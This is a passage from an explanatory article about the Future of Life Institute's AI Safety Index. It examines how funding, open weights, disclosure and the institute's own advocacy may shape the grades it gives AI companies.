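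Money explains the grades less well, as it did with safety research. Z.ai outscored the far more valuable xAI, and Anthropic outscored Meta and Alibaba. A company needs some money to run safety tests and hire researchers, but beyond that, the amount seems to matter less than how the company chooses to spend it.

The effect of open weights on safety grades is harder to assess, because it can't be separated in the Index from the effect of being based outside the United States. Mistral and the three Chinese companies, the only four in the Index that aren't American, all release weights. They average 0.64, compared with 1.78 for the American companies, which mostly keep the weights of their best models private.

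Mistral told Axios that the Index penalizes open models. It argued that businesses using its models can add whatever safety controls they need, and that public scrutiny of open models is a check on the power of a few companies. Mistral has a point about some indicators, such as the one on whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training. Stopping them is practically impossible once the weights are public. But Mistral can publish a safety framework or a whistleblower policy without closing its models, and Z.ai and Alibaba, which also release open models, scored more than twice as high.

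Open weights can also be a safety problem, as well as a disadvantage in the grading. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst in a separate comparison of how models behave as autonomous agents. Another "Safety Index", introduced on December 1, 2026 in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), also tests the models themselves. It measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, so a company could do well on it without publishing any safety policy.

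### Objections to the Index

The Future of Life Institute, which issues the grades, also campaigns for stronger AI laws and organized the 2025 statement against building superintelligence. When the July grades came out, its chair, Max Tegmark, told reporters that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". These views give the institute an interest in low grades, and it selects the indicators, the evidence and the experts. Two of the 37 indicators are support for its own superintelligence statement and answering its own survey.

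However, the institute doesn't seem to favor its supporters. Musk was an early one, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), but his company xAI still received an F. When the newspaper asked xAI about the previous edition's findings, the company replied "Legacy media lies" in what appeared to be an automated message.

The choice of experts is also open to question, because the panel includes no prominent skeptic of existential risk. The institute publishes only their average grades, so outsiders can't tell whether the experts agreed or whether one or two harsh graders lowered a company's average. But how harshly the panel grades matters less for comparing companies than for judging the whole industry, because the gaps between groups would be the same if every expert had given every company half a point more.

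The Index measures what companies disclose, which is a more serious problem for these comparisons. Five of the nine companies answered the survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai), and they have the five highest scores, averaging 1.83 compared with 0.58 for the other four. Answering might raise a score by giving the experts more to credit, or careful companies might be more willing to answer. xAI, the one company that stopped answering, had one of the largest drops in score, though it had other failings that year. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice.

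Relying on disclosure particularly disadvantages Chinese companies, which deal with regulators more than with the public. The institute gives its seven experts a summary of Chinese law for context, and one of them, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing. The institute concedes that nobody knows whether American companies are more likely to keep their voluntary promises than Chinese companies are to follow draft rules. Some indicators still suit Chinese companies poorly, such as reporting to the G7, which China doesn't belong to.

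Finally, the grades measure safety practices, not how much danger a company creates. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a public statement criticizing the risks Anthropic takes, released the day before the company sold shares to the public in November. More than 1,000 people have signed it, including Nobel laureates. The effort was led by the Center for AI Safety, which three years earlier had published a statement on extinction risk with Amodei's signature. The criticism is consistent with Anthropic's place at the top of the Index, because a company can take more precautions than any of its rivals and still be more dangerous than most of them if its models are the most capable.
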